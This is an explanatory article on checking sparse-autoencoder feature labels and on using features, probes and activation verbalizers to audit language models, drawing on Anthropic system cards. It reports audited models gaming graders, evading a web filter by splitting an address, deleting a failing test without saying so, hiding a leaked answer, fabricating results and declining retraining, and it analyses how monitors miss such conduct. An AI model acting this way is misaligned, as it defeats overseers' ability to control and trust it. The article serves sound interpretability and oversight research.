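The other measures show a similar pattern. One of the ordinary autoencoders reproduced 85% of the variance in the model's activations. The soft-frozen version reproduced 79%, the version with a fully frozen decoder 58%, and the version with a fully frozen encoder 60%. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of sparse autoencoders in general.

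They also trained four types of autoencoder on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, so they could check how many each type recovered. When some features were much more common than others, all four reproduced about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them among the most common. The fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong components.

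### Testing hundreds of features at once

A researcher who wants a "positive sentiment" feature can search the whole dictionary for one that correlates with sentiment. But among 32,768 features unrelated to sentiment, about 1,640 would pass a 5% significance test by chance.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addressed this with knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features. A knockoff has nearly the same correlations with the other features as the original does, but the procedure creates it without using the sentiment data. Enkhbayar then trained a classifier on 4,096 sentences from film reviews, using both the real features and their knockoffs. The statistic for feature j is

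Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|,

where βⱼ is the classifier's weight on the feature and β̃ⱼ is its weight on the knockoff. For an irrelevant feature, W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are due to chance. The cutoff is the smallest t for which

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1.

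This aims to keep the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected features that are irrelevant, at or below 10%.

Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active features from one layer of Pythia-70M and selected 129 (25%) with a cutoff of 0.158. The formula allows at most 11 features to have a W of −0.158 or less. If the method's assumptions hold, about 13 of the 129 selected features could be false discoveries.

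The test found no separate link to sentiment for the other 383 features (75%). Enkhbayar describes them as noise or spurious correlations, but the test doesn't support that. A feature that responds to dates could be real and have nothing to do with whether a review is positive. A sentiment feature could also fail the test because a similar one already gives the classifier the same information.

The guarantee is also less secure than it appears from the formula, because Enkhbayar generated the knockoffs from a Gaussian distribution. Real features are often exactly zero, so the knockoffs may be easy to tell apart from them. The test covered only the most active features, leaving out rare ones that might have more specific labels. A link to sentiment also doesn't validate a written label, since a feature labeled "negative opinions" could pass because it responds to the word "boring".

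### Retraining the autoencoder

Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. They matched the features one to one to maximize total cosine similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. By this measure, 42% of features were shared for Pythia 160M and 30% for Llama 3 8B. With nine seeds for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical autoencoder appeared in none of the other eight.

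A feature can have a good label and still have no close match in another autoencoder. One feature, labeled "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", had a detection score of 0.865. The feature paired with it in the other autoencoder had an average cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and seemed to respond to short groups of characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder usefully divides up a model's activations but doesn't give a complete list of the features the model uses.

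Later studies found very different rates:

| Study | Model | Directions compared | Features found in another run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | Encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | Encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Cho and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Decoder | 52–54% |
| Cho and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Decoder | 9–11% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | Decoder | about 75% |

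All of them used a cutoff of 0.7, so other differences must explain the range, probably including the amount of training. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, used 100 to 150 million tokens, while Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, used a billion. Cho and colleagues suspected that text unfamiliar to the language model was making features unstable. Training on text the model had written did produce more stable features than training on some collections of instructions, but not more stable than training on ordinary web text.

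Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each feature reappears. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. With ten times as much training, the unstable share levelled off at about 8%. These percentages also depend on the cosine cutoff of 0.7, because a stricter cutoff would make fewer features stable.

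Labels for unstable features used the word "substring" more often than labels for stable ones (38.9% against 11.3%) and "phrase" less often (4.1% against 32.0%). Given only the label, GPT-5 could tell with 88% accuracy whether a feature was stable. A label about a fragment of a word therefore suggests that the feature may not return. Removing unstable features also damaged the reconstruction much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to allow for how rarely unstable features are active.

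An unstable feature can still reflect something real. Suppose a group of related concepts occupies three dimensions of the model's activations. One autoencoder may place its features along one set of three axes, and another may use a rotated set. A feature equally close to all three of the other autoencoder's axes has a cosine of 1/√3, or 0.58, with each, so it has no match at a cutoff of 0.7. Both autoencoders cover the same space, but their features may need different labels. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence for this in GPT-2, where the unstable features of different runs occupied much the same space. They don't claim that this explains every unstable feature.

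Measuring stability can also reveal problems that label scores do not. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, although many labels still scored well. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on different amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features with a strict match rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. Label scores did not consistently improve with more data, and sometimes fell.

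One remedy is to combine several training runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from different seeds, removed near-duplicates, and built a new autoencoder from those that recurred across runs most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one. Choosing another design can also help. An older type of autoencoder had 81% stable features and almost no unstable ones, but it reproduced only 83% of the variance instead of 89%.

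### Checking a label by steering

Researchers can also test a label by steering, which means changing the feature's strength while the model generates text. When Ronge and colleagues strengthened the well-behaved coffee feature, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. Strengthening a feature for regret and sadness turned a cheerful sentence about summer into a sad one.

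Steering also exposed wrong labels. Suppressing the layer-29 feature labelled "references to coffee" in a sentence about a funeral made the model write "casket" instead of "coffin". This confirms that the feature affects words containing "coff", so "the token 'coff'" would be a better label.

The result of steering can depend on its strength. At a strength of 1, the only tennis feature in layer 16 changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer. At a strength of 2, the model wrote about tennis, then moved on to other sports. Testing at a single strength could therefore make a correct label look wrong, but a very high strength can push activations outside their normal range, as other interventions can.

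A successful edit also doesn't prove that the autoencoder learned the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether changing features could make a model place Paris in Japan but still give the city's language as French. Ordinary autoencoders scored about 0.72 to 0.74 on a set of such edits, and those with completely random decoder directions still scored 0.57 to 0.62. Each edit changes a group of features, however, so the scores are weak evidence about whether any single label is correct.

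Paulo and colleagues used steering to score a feature's description by how well it accounts for the effect of changing the feature. They found that some features that other scores miss can be explained this way. Without this method, a feature might seem meaningless if it has a clear effect on the next word but no obvious pattern in its activating texts.

### Uses that don't need an exact label

A label's accuracy matters less if researchers treat the label only as a suggestion. For example, if a feature's activity predicts which reviews readers find helpful, its label might suggest why, and researchers can test that explanation directly on new reviews. A wrong label would lead only to one failed test. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites two 2025 papers on such uses. One is about generating hypotheses, and the other is titled as a recommendation to use autoencoders to discover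 unknown concepts rather than to act on known ones.

Other uses of features need no labels. Cho and colleagues gave feature activations to classifiers that identify sentiment, grammatical errors and news topics. A classifier can learn which features help without anyone naming them, and it may not matter if training the autoencoder with another seed would have divided the same information differently.

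Researchers can also select components by a measured property instead of a description. Ait Hou and Hwa trained classifiers on GPT-2's neurons to identify the meanings of 20 ambiguous words. Classifiers that used only the quarter of neurons that best distinguished the meanings were 89.8% accurate, compared with 88.3% for all neurons and 83.6% for neurons that responded similarly to both meanings.

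## Safety audits that rely on labelled components

Developers who audit language models for safety use labels to suggest ideas to test. Sometimes they also use features with labels like "security bypass" to choose which of a model's actions people will review, and sometimes as evidence of why the model took an action.

A detailed public example is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on how the company tested Claude Mythos Preview, a language model it released only to selected partners. Anthropic analysed early versions of the model, so the behaviour in the report's examples may not be typical of the final version.

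### From a list of concepts to a flagged transcript

Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. The auditors listed concepts that worried them, including deception, distress, unsafe behaviour, awareness of being tested, and reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. An automated pipeline wrote pairs of texts that differed in one of these concepts, and the auditors used the pairs to find matching features. They also added features they had noticed while reading transcripts, the full records of the model's work on a task. These added features were already active in a suspicious transcript, so they are probably better at finding similar episodes than new kinds of misconduct.

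The auditors periodically sampled transcripts from post-training, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. They scored each transcript by a feature's highest activation on any token and flagged it if the score was in the 99th percentile of a calibration set. A Claude model then grouped the flagged transcripts into clusters and removed clusters with an uninteresting cause, such as a model reading about deception or writing a story with a deceitful character. From the rest, it kept those that showed notable or concerning behaviour, and people read the most concerning ones.

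Scoring a transcript by its highest activation lets one strong token trigger a flag, which suits brief events but also makes long transcripts more likely to be flagged. Suppose a transcript is 20 times as long as those in the calibration set, and each stretch of the usual length has an independent 1% chance of passing the cutoff. The whole transcript then has a 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%, chance of passing, even if the model does nothing unusual. Monitoring 20 unrelated features, each with its own 1% cutoff, would flag the same share of ordinary transcripts. Real activations are correlated, so the actual increase should be smaller.

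A percentile cutoff can also miss common behaviour. If 5% of the calibration transcripts contain deception and have the highest activations, a cutoff at the 99th percentile excludes four fifths of them. It would then fail to flag most similar transcripts from training.

### Why most flags are wrong

Because serious misconduct is rare, most of a monitor's flags will be false alarms even if the feature it uses is good, just as most images above the butterfly unit's lower cutoff were not monarchs. Suppose 100 of a million transcripts contain the behaviour, and the monitor flags 10,000 transcripts (1%), including 90 of those 100. Its hit rate is 90%, but 9,910 of its flags are false alarms, so its precision is only 0.9%.

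The table shows the results of applying two possible filters to these invented transcripts. The good filter keeps 95% of the correct flags and 2% of the false ones, while the weak filter keeps 50% and 20%.

| Stage | With the behaviour | Without it | Share with the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| All transcripts | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged | 90 | 9,910 | 0.9% |
| After the good filter | about 86 | about 198 | 30% |
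| After the weak filter | 45 | about 1,982 | 2.2% |

The feature is useful, since a transcript it flags is 90 times as likely to contain the behaviour as one picked at random from the million. But people would still have to read about 111 flagged transcripts to find one real case. The later filtering determines whether the system is usable and how many real cases it discards after the feature has flagged them.

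The filter reads the transcript, so it can recognise misconduct even if the feature's label is inaccurate. However, the filter is also a Claude model and may miss the same things as the model it is checking. It could also discard real misconduct that looks like fiction.

### What the flags led to

In one flagged episode, Mythos Preview searched the file system for information about how its task would be scored, and found the grading criteria. A "strategic manipulation" feature was active during the search. In another, the model had to complete a task in a web browser, decided its tools weren't enough, and opened an application finder to run system commands directly. Features for "snooping and stealthy investigation" and "security bypass" were active at the time.

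"Strategic manipulation" may be too strong a label for looking up grading criteria, but the label's accuracy hardly matters once someone has read the transcript, because the feature was only needed to flag the episode for review.

The interpretation of a third episode depends much more on the label. A coding task required Mythos Preview to delete files, but a bug had left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while the model considered this step. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model represented the step as morally wrong, and worried that rewarding such workarounds could teach the model to ignore restrictions. Emptying the files was a valid solution, so most of the concern comes from the feature's name. If the feature also responds to harmless admissions that something went wrong, the episode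 is much less worrying.

Labels also affect the interpretation of two apparent cover-ups in early versions of Mythos Preview. In the first, the model lacked permission to edit some files and got around this by inserting code into a configuration file. It designed the code to disable itself afterwards, with a comment that this would keep later file comparisons clean. Anthropic accepts that the comment is technically plausible, but a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" was active during the cleanup. The choice between an innocent explanation and a guilty one therefore depends partly on the label, which would have to be reliable enough to support that judgement.

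In the second case, Mythos Preview accidentally saw an answer that it had been told not to look up, and submitted it. It widened the confidence interval around the answer, reasoning in writing that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight". A feature for avoiding suspicion was also active, but the written reasoning is enough to show the concealment.

Auditors can also interpret similar labels in different ways. In another session, features for secrecy and policy violations were active while the model worked around a safety filter that had blocked one of its commands. Another method had suggested that the model regarded its workaround as legitimate, and Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the circumvention rather than a belief that it was wrong. That conclusion is sensible, but the "guilt and shame" feature might likewise track a topic rather than the model's judgement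 of its own conduct.

### Steering one feature in both directions

Anthropic tested some labels by steering. It reports a detailed result for a feature called "unsafe and risky code", but none that names "strategic manipulation". The test used a session in which Mythos Preview lacked the credentials to sign a code change and searched another program's memory for them.

Suppressing the feature made the model do the task by ordinary means, without considering the search. Strengthening it also made the search less common, because the model more often stopped, described the task as unsafe and refused. In some other settings, moderate strengthening increased the misconduct and further strengthening reduced it.

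Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and a negative attitude to it. A small increase might make the action more likely to come up, while a large one triggers refusal. Anthropic supports this by noting that the ten emotion directions most similar to the feature were all negative and intense, such as "disgusted" and "enraged". But the highest cosine similarity was 0.13, so the feature has little in common with any of them.

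The experiment partly supports the label. The feature affects how the model handles risky actions, and general damage from steering wouldn't easily explain why the two directions led to such different behaviour. But an auditor can't tell from a high activation whether the model is about to take the risky action or refuse it.

A second set of experiments shows that a direction's name can be a poor guide to its effect. Anthropic cut transcripts off just before a destructive action, such as deleting files without permission, and had the model continue from there. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made destructive actions more common, while steering towards frustration or paranoia made them less common, apparently because the model deliberated more before acting. These directions came from comparing activations on stories about characters with different emotions, not from the sparse autoencoder.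 Anthropic also tried autoencoder features whose interpretations seemed relevant, but the three groups it lists as having reliable effects contain only emotion and personality directions.

The effects of individual features also often changed during post-training. A steering test therefore supports a label only for the version of the model that was tested, so auditors would need to repeat it as training continues.

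### When nothing is flagged

An absence of flags is weak evidence that a model is safe, partly because the autoencoder may have no feature for the behaviour. Anthropic seems to have found an example when Mythos Preview had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and didn't mention this in its report. A method that turns activations into text produced descriptions of a grader on about 10% of the tokens, but the auditors found no active feature for awareness of a grader. They suspect that the autoencoder was too small to have learned one, in which case lowering the cutoff wouldn't help.

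Sampling can also miss a behaviour. If it occurs in one transcript in 10,000 and auditors examine 10,000 at random, they have a 37% chance of seeing no example, however good their features are.

To see how little a clean result can prove, suppose auditors start with a 10% suspicion that a model sabotages some of its work. If their monitoring would reveal the sabotage half of the time, and careful review clears all false alarms, finding nothing lowers the suspicion only to

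(0.10 × 0.5)/(0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90) = 5.3%.

With a 90% chance of detection, it would fall to 1.1%. Auditors seldom know which detection rate applies, because nobody has a complete list of the misconduct in real training transcripts.

A feature's inactivity is more informative when the same feature is active elsewhere in the transcript. In the case of the leaked answer, no concerning features were active when Mythos Preview wrote the search that revealed it. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and privileged information became strongly active. Anthropic inferred that the search was an accident. The later activity makes that inference more convincing because it shows that the autoencoder had relevant features and that they could respond in this session.

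Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that the flags had revealed, but never trained the model directly on feature activations. Avoiding such training helps keep the features useful for auditing, because a model rewarded for keeping a "deception" feature inactive might learn to deceive without activating it.

### Audits with a known answer

Researchers can measure what an audit misses by planting a problem and asking people who haven't been told what it is to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to seek high ratings from the automated judges used in training, even where those judges were known to be wrong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it.

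The three successful teams had access to the model's internals and training data, while the fourth could only prompt the model. The successful teams' methods included sparse-autoencoder features, tests of the model's behaviour and searches of the training data. Features can therefore be part of a successful audit, but the result doesn't show that they were enough on their own. In this setting, a team could follow up a suggestive label by looking for related training documents, so a misleading label would waste some time but need not lead to a wrong conclusion.

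*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) gave auditors the harder problem of detecting sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. One team prepared several models, some of which hid part of their ability, and another team tried to identify the ones that did. The auditors could not reliably distinguish the sandbagging models from the honest ones.

Features gave these auditors both useful and misleading leads, and opinions on the features' value were divided. A misleading lead is harder to correct here than in the search for a hidden objective. Features labelled as relating to mistakes or failure may also be active in an honest model that is simply bad at a task, and there may be no document that explains why the model did badly. Auditors would need to know how often the same features are active in honest models of similar ability.

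Further training on the test tasks consistently restored the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. The training could still be a useful precaution for a developer who wants to know what a model can do, whether or not it had been holding back.

### Turning activations into text

Anthropic also uses activation verbalizers, which don't depend on a fixed dictionary of features. An activation verbalizer is a language model trained to write a short description of the activation at one token. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe a version called a natural language autoencoder (NLA), in which one part turns the activation into text and another tries to rebuild the activation from that text.

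The verbalizer can describe concepts for which the sparse autoencoder has no feature, and each description applies to one activation rather than to every time a feature is active. But a description can contain made-up details even when the activation can be rebuilt from it, because successful rebuilding only shows that the text as a whole carries information about the activation. Anthropic warns of this and gives more weight to concepts that recur across several tokens. This helps against random errors but less against systematic ones, because the same verbalizer writes every description and nearby activations contain much of the same information.

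In the session with the deleted test file, the system prompt had told Mythos Preview that most of its reward would come from making the failing tests pass. The descriptions of grading might therefore reflect what the model had just read rather than reasoning about how to satisfy a grader. Some descriptions were more specific, such as a worry about a penalty for deleting tests. Anthropic did not test whether awareness of grading affected the model's behavior.

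Comparing test conversations with ordinary use is a better check. Anthropic applied the verbalizer to simulated conversations designed to test the model's behaviour, after removing those that openly mentioned testing. About 7.6% of the model's turns showed some awareness of being tested, mostly without the model mentioning it in its text, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In 465 transcripts from real use inside the company, seven of about 2,700 turns (roughly 0.3%) showed hidden awareness.

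If false alarms were equally rare in the tests, they would account for about 4% of the positive turns. But Anthropic notes that false alarms might be more common in high-stakes situations, which appear far more often in the tests. At a false-alarm rate of 3%, they would account for about 40% of the positive turns. Real high-stakes conversations would make a better comparison group.

Anthropic built a second measure of test awareness by subtracting the average activation on ordinary prompts from the average on matching prompts that mentioned a test. This measure was noisy and only weakly correlated with judgements based on the verbalizer's text. Both methods had clearly flagged the examples Anthropic published, which makes those examples more convincing but doesn't show which measure is right when they disagree. Two scores for the same label can select different things, as also happens with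 grid cells.

### How later audits changed

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes a broader search. The auditors used probes rather than autoencoder features. Probes are detectors trained to recognise chosen concepts from activations. The auditors ran them on every transcript for most of post-training, which made them less likely to miss rare behaviour than if they had only sampled transcripts. A Claude model again grouped and filtered the highest-scoring transcripts, and people reviewed the most concerning ones.

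One of the more useful flags came from a probe whose label seemed irrelevant. A "feeling bored" probe flagged a session in which Mythos 5 found the finished solution to its coding task in the project's history and used it. The task didn't forbid this, but the model described its choices as ordinary engineering and didn't mention the solution in its final report. The probe helped reviewers find behavior that its label didn't suggest, which is a reason not to treat such a probe's scores as measurements of boredom.

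The auditors then gave the most concerning transcripts to a Claude-based investigator equipped with an NLA, as they had done for Claude Opus 4.8 with other tools. The investigator looked for places where the model's internal representations seemed to conflict with its stated reasoning. In one test, the instructions forbade direct internet access and a filter rejected a web address. Mythos 5 wrote that it would check whether the network was reachable. It then split the address into fragments that the filter wouldn't recognise. The NLA's output described this as a trick to bypass the filter.

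In this example, the command itself is strong evidence, but other examples rely almost entirely on the NLA. Mythos 5 once stopped an exhaustive search after one step. The NLA's descriptions mentioned a token budget running out, although 2.43 million tokens remained. Anthropic suggests that this mistaken association partly caused the early stop. To test that explanation, researchers would have to change the representation and see whether the model continued.

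In another conversation, Mythos 5 calmly declined to consent to retraining and said it would not sabotage anything, while the NLA produced phrases about resisting shutdown and weighing sabotage. Anthropic cautions against reading these phrases as the model's real position, because the conversation was about its autonomy and the phrases might reflect associations with that subject. The same caution applies to less dramatic descriptions. An investigator told to look for conflicts is likely to find some, so it would help to know how many it reports in ordinary transcripts.

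As well as reading the NLA's descriptions of grader awareness, Anthropic used probes to corroborate them and steered against the representation in coding tasks. In the tasks it considered most open to exploitation, steering mainly changed the model's superficial communication habits. Anthropic found no reason to think that grader awareness was causing serious harm. It ran these tests on another version of the model, so the results may not hold for the final Mythos 5.

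By September 2026, the order of work had changed. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) describes an NLA investigator that started from transcripts already flagged by behavioural monitoring. Claude grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups. The NLA then helps to explain suspicious behaviour that another method has found, so a poor description is less likely to hide an episode, though it could still give people a wrong explanation. Starting from flagged transcripts also makes internal monitoring less likely to find something that looks harmless from outside.

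One of the examples can be checked against the facts. An early version of Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that one strategy had won decisively in its runs. The report was false, because the model had no tool for running code. The NLA described the passage as fabricated and the experiment as never run, which is correct about the events. It is harder to establish whether the model knew it was making the result up, because the verbalizer is also a language model and might have inferred the fabrication from information about the context in the activation.

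The next card quantified the investigators' readings. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that a judge model rated each transcript for Claude Mythos 5.2 from 1 to 10 on several internal states. A score of at least 6 meant that the readings connected the state to something concrete the model did. For awareness of being tested, 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts reached this cutoff, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

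This is again a response score with a cutoff, so the percentages could depend heavily on how the judge separates a 5 from a 6. The score also combines two questions, whether the model represented the situation as a test and whether this influenced its choice. A judge can be persuaded of a connection that no one has tested by intervening.

cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how test awareness changes the model's behaviour. Anthropic had earlier tried to measure this in Mythos Preview by suppressing three directions related to testing and observation. Misconduct increased moderately, mainly because the model cooperated more with harmful requests, while the effects on deception and self-preservation were limited. Suppressing unrelated directions served as a control. An experiment of this kind says more about whether awareness matters than the share of transcripts in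 which it appears, although it depends on having found the right directions.

### Attention heads that affect refusal

Some safety labels are based on ablating a component rather than on observing when it activates. Researchers call an attention head a "safety head" if removing it makes a model much less likely to refuse harmful requests. The drop in refusals is direct evidence that the model's refusals depend on the head.

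Ablating a head can reduce refusals even if the choice between refusing and answering is computed elsewhere. The head may only pass on information from earlier components that detect harmful requests, or carry something more general that later components need. Ablation can also impair several abilities at once, so a fall in refusals is hard to interpret without checking whether the model still processes requests correctly and answers harmless ones normally.

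The score can also miss a head if other heads compensate when it is removed, so an auditor who monitored only the labelled heads could overlook part of the mechanism. The label "head whose removal reduces refusal" is closer to what the experiment measures than "safety head" is.
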